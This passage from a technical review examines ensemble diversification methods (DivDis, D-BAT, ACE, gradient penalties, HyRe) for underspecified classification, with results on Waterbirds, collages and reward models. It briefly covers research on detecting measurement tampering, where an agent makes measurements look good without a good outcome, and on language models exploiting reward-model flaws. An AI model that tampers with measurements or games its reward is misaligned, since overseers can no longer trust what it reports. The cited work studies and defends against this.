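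At a mix rate of 1, this pair minimizes D-BAT's term, just as the two true concepts do. DivDis can exclude the pair with its penalty on label proportions, because one head labels every conflicting photograph a camel and the other labels every one a cow. Since these heads disagree in only one direction, ACE excludes the pair if each disagreement group has its own bound, but the variant that pools the groups does not. Besides correcting for unbalanced classes, the penalty and the separate bounds prevent heads from disagreeing merely by shifting their thresholds.

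### Mixed heads in trained networks

Daniels and colleagues provide some direct evidence of mixing on Waterbirds. They used the original dataset, where about 5% of the training images break the pairing of bird and background. They trained both heads on bird labels in one condition, and one head on bird labels and one on background labels in the other. For each concept, the table gives the average accuracy of the head that matched it better.

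| Method | Bird, bird labels only | Background, bird labels only | Bird, both kinds of label | Background, both kinds of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 91.7% | 92.4% |
| ACE, 10% bound | 88.9% | 74.0% | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| ACE, 50% bound | 92.8% | 90.7% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 89.6% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | – | – |

The second DivDis head classified backgrounds poorly when it had only bird labels. With background labels, its accuracy rose by almost 20 points, so the network could recognize backgrounds well, but the diversity objective had not isolated that feature. The exceptions in the training data may explain part of the gap, because they penalize a head that uses only the background to predict bird labels. But ACE with a 50% bound was trained on data with the same exceptions and reached 90.7%.

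An ensemble can still contain the intended hypothesis when its proxy head is mixed. DivDis recognized birds almost equally well in both conditions, and a designer who wants a bird classifier doesn't need the other head. But the bird head also seems to have relied partly on the background, since its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background was 67.7% with bird labels alone and 66.9% with both kinds.

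D-BAT is the clearest case in which mixing hurt the intended head. That head's bird accuracy rose from 60.2% to 89.6% when the other head was given background labels, although the 60.2% varied widely between runs. Daniels and colleagues suggest that the labels helped the first head learn a cleaner version of the background, so disagreeing with it pushed the second head toward the bird. When a method trains heads in sequence, a first head that mixes features can therefore cause the next head to mix them too.

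Language models offer evidence on the related question of which solution training finds when almost any solution has a low loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) also proved a result about Burns's search for truth-like features that resembles the rearrangements above. Burns's method gives probabilities to a statement and its negation, and its loss is low when the two add up to one and are far from 50%. Any solution can be changed to match any other classification of the questions by replacing both probabilities p with 1 − p wherever its answers differ from that classification. This change leaves a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike exactly the same.

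In one experiment, each prompt contained a movie review and a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The search found Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, a general description of Alice's views replaced her stated opinion. Almost half of the searches, which differed only in their random starting points, then followed Alice on the questions those views concerned.

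Both results were prominent features that a person could name, rather than arbitrary scrambled rules of the kind the theorem allows. This suggests that a linear search's bias toward prominent features excludes most strange solutions, but the search can still select the wrong feature. The searches had no labels and no diversity term, so the experiments do not show what happens when a penalty pushes a third or fourth head away from all the prominent features.

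### What could rule out mixed heads

Daniels and colleagues answer that ACE tends to push boundaries into the gaps between clusters of data. This helps if each cluster belongs to one class and the gaps match human concepts. An equal blend of two features then does badly because its boundary runs through the clusters where the features conflict.

Parity, however, also has its boundaries in the gaps between clusters, as do all the other rules in the 120 sets. If the eight combinations of three concepts are clusters at the corners of a cube, the animal rule separates the clusters at the ends of four of the cube's 12 edges, while parity separates them along all 12. Avoiding dense regions can exclude blends that cut through clusters, but excluding parity also requires a preference for simple boundaries.

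The Waterbirds results only partly support this approach. Both versions of ACE push boundaries into gaps, but with bird labels alone, the version with a 10% bound recognized backgrounds barely better than DivDis did. The amount of disagreement ACE required must therefore have mattered too. Daniels and colleagues also cite a proof that training a model on its own confident predictions can reduce its reliance on spurious features, but the proof assumes the model favors the intended feature from the start.

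A second remedy is to favor heads that use few features by penalizing the sum of absolute weights. This helps when the heads must be perpendicular and have a fixed length. At length 1, a head that uses a single feature has a sum of 1, a head rotated by 30 degrees has 1.37, and each of the four evenly blended heads has 2, so the penalty is lowest when each head uses one feature. The penalty does not help with a single linear model and two equal features, because every blend with positive weights adding up to 1 has the same penalty.

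This requires a representation in which each concept has its own coordinate. Medical records come close. Ross and colleagues trained ensembles to predict deaths in intensive care from laboratory results, vital signs and basic patient data. Two intensive-care clinicians examined which measurements each model relied on. The differences between models helped reveal redundant measurements, particularly blood urea nitrogen and creatinine, which both rise when the kidneys fail. Photographs have no coordinate for "cow", and Locatello and colleagues proved that one can't be learned from unlabeled data without further assumptions.

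In *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) train as many locally independent models as the data support, expecting this to produce functions that cannot be broken down further. When a reviewer asked whether every model might be a mixture, Teney and colleagues cited this work but conceded that nothing guarantees a meaningful separation. They warn that too few models may blend reliable and spurious features, and that too many may split the intended solution into parts. Training the maximum number does not ensure separation in the four-feature example, because four perpendicular linear heads are the maximum whether each uses one feature or all four.

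The other proposal, in *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022), restricts models to the ways real inputs vary. This can exclude classifiers that differ only in their response to meaningless pixel noise, which make up many of the perpendicular models in a space of a million dimensions. But animals and backgrounds both vary in real photographs, so the restriction still allows a classifier that blends the two.

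Designers who know how the concepts relate can build that knowledge into the loss. Daniels and colleagues did this with language models for measurement tampering detection, where a system must tell whether an outcome is good or an agent has only made the measurements look good. In their datasets, the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the two concepts can disagree in only one direction. ACE rewarded only that kind of disagreement. The intended head is also known in advance, because it is the one that answers "bad" when the heads differ. ACE outperformed DivDis on both datasets, but a method that looks for traces of tampering did best.

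Labeling known proxies is the most direct remedy, and the Waterbirds table shows how much it can help. The background labels were informative there because bird and background differed on 5% of the training images. When the correlation is complete, the background labels for the training images are identical to the bird labels, so they add nothing. Someone would have to label backgrounds in the target data, which is feasible for a proxy that people have already noticed.

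Even then, an unknown proxy can remain. If designers in the three-concept example use target labels to fix one head as a perfect ground classifier, the share of zero-loss sets that include the animal rule rises only from 15% to 22%. If they also fix a second head as a perfect weather classifier, four rules for the third head still give zero diversity loss, including the animal rule and parity.

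## What trained networks find, and whether more heads help

The blends and parity rules in the previous section are possible solutions, but training might rarely produce them. This is easiest to check when experimenters build the data themselves, because they then know how many features predict the label. Teney and colleagues built such a dataset for *Evading the Simplicity Bias*.

### Four features known in advance

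Each image is a collage of four small gray pictures: a handwritten digit (0 or 1), a photographed house number (0 or 1), a garment (pullover or coat) and a vehicle (car or truck). In the 51,200 training collages, each picture alone is enough to predict the label. In each of the four test sets, a different picture predicts the label and the other three vary at random. A head that relies only on the vehicle therefore does well on one test set and scores about 50% on the others.

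The table gives the best head's accuracy on each test set, which tests whether the ensemble contains each of four possible intended rules. The ceiling is the accuracy of a network of the same kind whose training labels depended only on the picture being tested. For vehicles it is only 68.7%, partly because each picture is 8 by 8 pixels. Lee and colleagues later ran DivDis on the same collages.

| Method | Models or heads | Digit | House number | Garment | Vehicle |
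|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | – | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training | 32 | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| DivDis | 2 | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis | 4 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 8 | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 16 | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 32 | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
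| Gradient penalty | 64 | 95.5% | 80.9% | 70.7% | 60.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 96 | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

Thirty-two ordinary training runs with different random seeds all learned only the digit. If the intended rule had been any of the other three, none of the runs would have learned it.

Both diversity methods found more, and adding heads or models helped. Going from two heads to four improved DivDis's result for every picture. With the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues, going from 8 models to 96 added 12 points on garments and 6 on vehicles. The dip on house numbers at 16 models is within the variation between runs. Even in large sets, more models relied on the digit or the garment than on the other two pictures, so extra models helped partly by giving more chances that at least one would rely on a less favored picture.

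The vehicle was the hardest feature. Four DivDis heads gained only 3.4 of the 18.7 points between chance and the ceiling, so designers who wanted a vehicle classifier would have gotten one barely better than chance. A set of 96 models gained 11.7 points.

The results for two DivDis heads also point to the mixing described earlier. The four pictures vary independently in the test data, so a head that matches the digit 98.1% of the time can match any other picture at most 51.9% of the time. The second head must then be responsible for both the 66.5% on house numbers and the 62.5% on garments. It either blended the two features or learned one in some runs and the other in the rest.

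Each method had an advantage in this comparison. DivDis had unlabeled collages in which the four pictures varied independently, the ideal condition for its diversity term, while the gradient penalty used only the training data. But the DivDis heads shared all but their last layer, so four heads had 3,496 parameters in total, compared with 54,304 for 16 separate models. These counts imply that every DivDis head used the same 16 internal features, so a network about the size of a single model had to represent all four pictures. This may be one reason DivDis did so poorly on vehicles.

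Most models trained with the gradient penalty specialized. In one set of 32, the best house-number model scored 79% on house numbers and about 51% on digits and vehicles. The separation was imperfect, since the best vehicle model also scored 56% on garments.

### Diversity without new features

The gradient penalty is much more fragile than the table suggests. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented it, 16 models did about as well as in the original experiment, but 8 models scored only 50.9% on vehicles. When they doubled the width and height of the collages to 32 by 32 pixels, 16 models scored 99.8% on the digit and no more than 52% on anything else. The larger collages hardly affected DivDis, which with four heads scored 73.0% on house numbers, 69.2% on garments and 52.7% on vehicles.

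Models can satisfy the gradient penalty by using different pixels of the same digit. The digit covers 64 pixels at the original resolution, enough for 64 perpendicular gradients, and 256 at the higher resolution. DivDis avoids this problem because it compares predictions, and two classifiers that identify the same digit from different pixels still make the same predictions.

Teney and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained models one at a time instead of together. Each new model used another pixel of the digit, and none used a different picture. Sharing layers also made the penalty ineffective. When 16 or 32 models shared all but their last layer, none scored above 51% on anything except the digit. *Predicting is not Understanding* explains that the shared layers can copy one feature into several channels, and each model can then read a different copy.

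Teney and colleagues applied that paper's remedy, which restricts models to the ways real inputs vary. They first estimated that the collages vary in about 24 independent ways, far fewer than their number of pixels. They then trained a separate model to represent this variation, using unlabeled data that included the test collages, and penalized classifiers for responding to anything else. With 4 to 24 classifiers, the method gave excellent results. With more than 24 it broke down, as expected, because a 24-dimensional space can have only 24 mutually perpendicular directions.

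The ceilings in this experiment were slightly different, at 92.4% for house numbers, 80.8% for garments and 68.6% for vehicles. Eight classifiers reached 85.1%, 61.1% and 62.1%. Teney and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifiers. They assigned each pixel to the classifier that responded to it most strongly and replaced each classifier's other pixels with values from random images. This raised accuracy to 90.9%, 81.4% and 67.4%, so the set contained a nearly optimal classifier for each of the four features. With the original gradient penalty alone, 128 models reached only 61.5% on vehicles.

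The pixel assignment suits collages because each feature has its own region. It might also separate an animal from its background, but it could not separate the animal's shape from its color, because both occupy the same pixels.

### Photographs with an unknown number of features

Nobody has a list of the predictive features in natural photographs, so nobody can say in advance how many heads are enough. Benoit and colleagues increased the number of heads from two to five on two datasets. On the version of Waterbirds with complete correlation, they measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The other dataset, Office-Home, contains 65 kinds of everyday object. They used product pictures and clip art as training images and ordinary photographs as target images.

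The experiments used the second-best pretrained network for each method and dataset, to see whether extra heads could make up for a less suitable starting point. The table shows the accuracy of the best head, and the last column shows the result for the best network with only two heads.

| Dataset and method | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads | Best network, 2 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
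| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

Extra heads never closed more than a small part of the gap. In the D-BAT rows, the best head's accuracy cannot fall as heads are added, because D-BAT leaves earlier heads unchanged. On Waterbirds, its third, fourth and fifth heads each scored about 45%, well below the second. DivDis trains all its heads together, so adding heads can make the best one worse, as happened on Office-Home.

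On Waterbirds, the accuracy of DivDis's best head dropped as the number of heads rose further, toward 64. Benoit and colleagues did not test D-BAT with that many heads because it would have taken too much compute.

This drop probably comes from the loss function. Preliminary checks by Benoit and colleagues suggested that training no longer minimizes the diversity term well with more than about eight heads, because the term is an average over all pairs. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so if two heads are identical, their mutual information of 0.69 raises the average by only 0.0003, and separating them would barely reduce the loss. In the objective as Benoit and colleagues write it, each head also keeps the full weight of its own training loss, while the weight of its average similarity to the other heads is inversely proportional to the number of heads. At 64 heads, that weight is 1/32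 of what it is at two. A larger weight on the diversity term could offset this decrease. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalizing the most similar pair instead of the average, which would address the problem of identical heads.

Four heads clearly beat two on the collages, so the flat results between two and five heads on Waterbirds need a different explanation. Waterbirds may have few useful features to find. If bird and background are the only ones, a third head can only copy one of them, blend them or pick up something irrelevant. Or the second-best networks may not represent birds well enough for any head to classify them reliably, which adding heads cannot fix.

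Results from other natural images also suggest that the benefit of extra heads depends on the data. *Predicting is not Understanding* tested the restricted gradient penalty on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue images from hospitals that supplied no training data. It trained linear classifiers on features from a fixed pretrained network. The best classifier's accuracy rose with the number of classifiers and leveled off at about 10 to 14, close to the estimated 12 dimensions in which the features vary. With 12 classifiers, the best one reached 81.6%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. However, the best classifier for one unfamiliar hospital was usually not the best for another.

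The same method showed no clear trend on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. The best of 3 models answered 68.7% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the best of 16 answered 69.3%. On questions with unusual answers, the figures were 72.5% and 71.5%.

### The best member and the average member

The best score can rise as an ensemble grows even if the ensemble has found no new feature. The best of 64 models will usually score higher than the best of 8 even if all come from the same training procedure, because scores vary by chance from run to run. The experimenters also pick the winner by its score on the test set, which favors models that happened to do well on those particular images.

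*Evading the Simplicity Bias* reports enough detail to examine this. One of its datasets, BAR, has photographs of six activities whose usual setting changes between training and testing, such as from rock to ice for climbing. The last column below gives the accuracy when all the models' predictions are combined.

| Training method | Models | Average model | Best model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
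| Ordinary | 64 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 63.1% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 64 | 63.7% | 67.0% | 64.5% |
| Penalty on similar gradients | 8 | 64.9% | 66.8% | 65.9% |
| Penalty on similar gradients | 64 | 64.4% | 67.1% | 66.1% |

The diversity penalty raised the best model's accuracy by 2.2 points over ordinary training and the average accuracy by 2.4, so it seems to have improved the whole set instead of producing one exceptional member. A penalty that discourages large gradients but does nothing to make models differ produced an almost equally good best model. Going from 8 models to 64 added 0.3 points, no more than the variation between runs.

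According to Teney and colleagues, the average is higher because ordinary training finds the simplest rule, so any pressure to differ leads to more complex rules, which happen to work better on BAR. They stress that this will not hold for every task.

On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the diversity penalty slightly widened the gap between the best model and a random one. Averaged over the four styles, the best of 64 models improved from 82.9% to 84.2%, and a random single model from 82.0% to 82.9%. To check whether the best model had just been lucky, the researchers took the model with the best score on paintings and tested it on a different dataset. It scored 79.7, against 74.6 for the best ordinarily trained model, on a measure where 50 is chance. This result is better evidence than the small gain on PACS that the penalty added a useful new member to the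 ensemble.

### Architecture and pretraining

Benoit and colleagues found that the choice of network mattered far more than the number of heads. They compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The architectures were ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Some networks had learned from labeled ImageNet photographs, and others from the same photographs without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches (MAE) or by producing similar outputs for different crops of an image (DINO). The table shows five of the ten combinations. The D-BAT columns give the accuracy of D-BAT's second head.

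| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: D-BAT | Waterbirds: DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary | Office-Home: D-BAT | Office-Home: DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| Transformer, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
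| Transformer, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| Transformer, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

For each method and dataset, the best of the ten networks beat the second-best by about 10 to 21 points. No network was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to which network would do best, since the MAE transformer ranked first on ImageNet after fine-tuning but did not come first in any of these comparisons.

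Diversity helped much more on Waterbirds than on Office-Home. On Waterbirds, it raised the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-50 from 30% to about 70%, so that network had features for recognizing birds that ordinary training failed to use. Without pretraining, the best head reached only 25%. On Office-Home, nearly all of the success came from pretraining. Diversity made little difference for most networks and sometimes lowered accuracy. With the best network, DivDis scored five points below ordinary training.

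Diversity training did matter on Waterbirds, and choosing between ordinary models was no substitute. In Lee and colleagues' own experiments, picking the better of two independently trained models gave 36.0% on the worst group, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. (Benoit and colleagues used a different version of the dataset and left out random alterations of the training images, which may explain their lower figure for DivDis.)

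Benoit and colleagues recommend that future methods give each head a different architecture and pretraining. The heads would then be less likely to fail for the same reason, such as a network that cannot represent the intended feature.

### Structured rules that are still wrong

A diversity term might push heads toward the meaningless labelings that make up most of the consistent set. Benoit and colleagues tested this with the agreement score introduced earlier. They trained new networks using each head's predictions as labels and measured how often those networks agreed on new images.

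| Labels on the target data | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random labels | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT heads | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis heads | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The CIFAR-10 training data was constructed so that the true two-class labeling always matched a different labeling that networks learn easily. In the target data, the two labelings disagreed on half of the images. None of the networks in the table were pretrained.

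The heads had agreement scores close to those of the true labels, or higher, so they had not learned random labelings, and inductive bias was still guiding them toward rules that networks tend to learn. But their accuracy was not far above chance on CIFAR-10, and their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was well below chance. Two other architectures gave similar results on CIFAR-10, with agreement between 0.85 and 0.90 and accuracy between 56% and 59%.

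Pretraining on ImageNet changed which rule the heads learned without making the rules more structured. On Waterbirds, the DivDis heads' agreement score fell slightly, from 0.91 to 0.86, while worst-group accuracy rose from 28.9% to 81.3%. D-BAT's agreement score fell from 0.89 to 0.86, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 25.3% to 59.1%.

This answers one of the worries about counting, at least for two heads. Meaningless labelings, though far more numerous, are a smaller practical problem than natural but wrong ones. A preference for rules that networks learn easily does not distinguish the intended rule from natural but wrong rules, and it may favor the wrong ones.

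### Changing the target data can reverse which network is better

The best network also depends on the target data. Benoit and colleagues showed this by constructing a case in which the ranking of an MLP (a plain network of fully connected layers) and ResNet-18 reverses when the target data changes.

The experiment used a two-class labeling of CIFAR-10 as the intended rule and two other labelings as proxies. The MLP learned the first proxy more readily than the intended rule, and ResNet-18 learned the second more readily than the intended rule. All three labelings agreed on every one of the roughly 12,000 training images. Ordinary training on these images should therefore lead the MLP to the first proxy and ResNet-18 to the second.

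They then selected two sets of unlabeled images. In the first, the intended rule was always the opposite of the MLP's proxy and agreed with ResNet-18's proxy half the time. In the second, the roles were reversed. D-BAT with two heads gave these accuracies on new images of the same kind:

| Target data | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule opposes the MLP's proxy | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Intended rule opposes ResNet-18's proxy | 55.4% | 77.0% |

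The training images were the same in all four cases. D-BAT did well only when the intended rule was the opposite of the proxy its first head had learned, as its diversity term requires.

The mix rate therefore depends on which proxy a network learns as well as on the dataset. The same unlabeled images can have a mix rate of 1 for one architecture and 0.5 for another, so an estimate made for one network may not hold for the next.

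The reversal was weaker with a vision transformer in place of the MLP. When the target data suited the transformer, it scored 76.4% and ResNet-18 scored 58.1%. When the data suited ResNet-18, the transformer scored 68.1% and ResNet-18 scored 79.0%. In the MLP experiment, the accuracies changed gradually as the researchers moved gradually from one set of target images to the other. They built these cases deliberately, as in an adversarial attack, so the results show that such reversals are possible but not how common they are. They tested only D-BAT, though they expect DivDis to behave similarly.

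### Ensembles of reward models

Language model developers have used ensembles for a related problem. They train a network, called a reward model, on human judgments to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has a flaw, such as overrating long answers, the language model can learn to exploit it.

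In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues trained several reward models on the same preferences. The models were about equally accurate on familiar data but scored the answers of newly trained language models very differently. Combining their scores reduced exploitation, especially when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs rather than differing only in fine-tuning. Some exploitation remained because all the reward models shared some errors. For example, they could all favor answers written as lists.

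A combined score can be useful even if no member is right, as long as the members make different mistakes, but containment requires one member that is right. The shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found are a problem for both, because if every reward model overrates lists, neither averaging the models nor choosing one will remove the error. The advantage of separate pretraining fits the results of Benoit and colleagues, since a new random seed for fine-tuning leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

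More recent work selects among the members instead of averaging them. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) puts 100 heads on a language model with two billion parameters, which adds only 550,000 parameters, or 0.03%. Each head's output is the sum of what the head has learned to compute and the output of its own small, fixed random network. These random networks keep the heads somewhat different, even though all the heads train on the same data and no diversity term pushes them apart.

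The ambiguity here also differs in kind, because people disagree about which answers are best. Several heads may each capture a legitimate preference, and the intended rule varies from user to user. The method, HyRe, gives each head a weight proportional to e^(−L), where L is the number of mistakes the head makes on a few examples the user has labeled. A head that makes four fewer mistakes than another gets about 55 times as much weight.

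A well-chosen single head often did better than the plain average of all the heads, especially on data far from the training distribution. Averaging blurs the differences between heads that have learned different preferences. With one to five labeled examples for each user or task, HyRe improved accuracy by 20% across 32 personalization tasks.

One of their experiments used two often conflicting sets of preferences, one for helpful answers and one for harmless answers. A reward model fine-tuned on the helpful set agreed with only 32.6% of the harmless preferences.

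| Model | Helpful preferences | Harmless preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the heads | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| Heads reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| Heads reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned for helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned for harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

Reweighting for harmlessness gained about 7 points, but fine-tuning reached 73.3%. The heads probably did not include one that represented the harmless preferences well, though there may also have been too few labels to identify the best head. Lee, Williams and colleagues state that reweighting cannot recover a target that the heads cannot jointly express, and they found reweighting ineffective when the inputs changed greatly.

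They also tested a five-feature version of the earlier linear problem, in which all the features share a sign in training, and used a random linear rule to label the target data. Reweighting 100 heads beat fine-tuning when there were few target labels. With many labels, fine-tuning did better because it can create a new rule, whereas reweighting can only choose or combine existing ones.

In a second artificial test, the training labels came from many simulated people, each with a different linear rule. The average of the heads matched the consensus, while individual heads matched individual people more closely. Strengthening the random networks made the heads more diverse, which increased the agreement between a new person and the closest head without adding more heads.

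Rubinstein and Scimeca (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, try to make diversity training practical for large datasets. They note that earlier methods needed a separate collection of unfamiliar inputs and had worked only at small scale. Their method finds difficult examples during training and encourages the models to disagree on them. On ImageNet, they report large benefits on unfamiliar data, both from combining the models' predictions and from averaging their weights into a single model. Such gains can come from canceling out the members' separate errors, even if the best member is no better than before. When the animal and the background are completely correlated, they indicate the same label even in the difficult training photographs, so disagreement there cannot separate the two rules.
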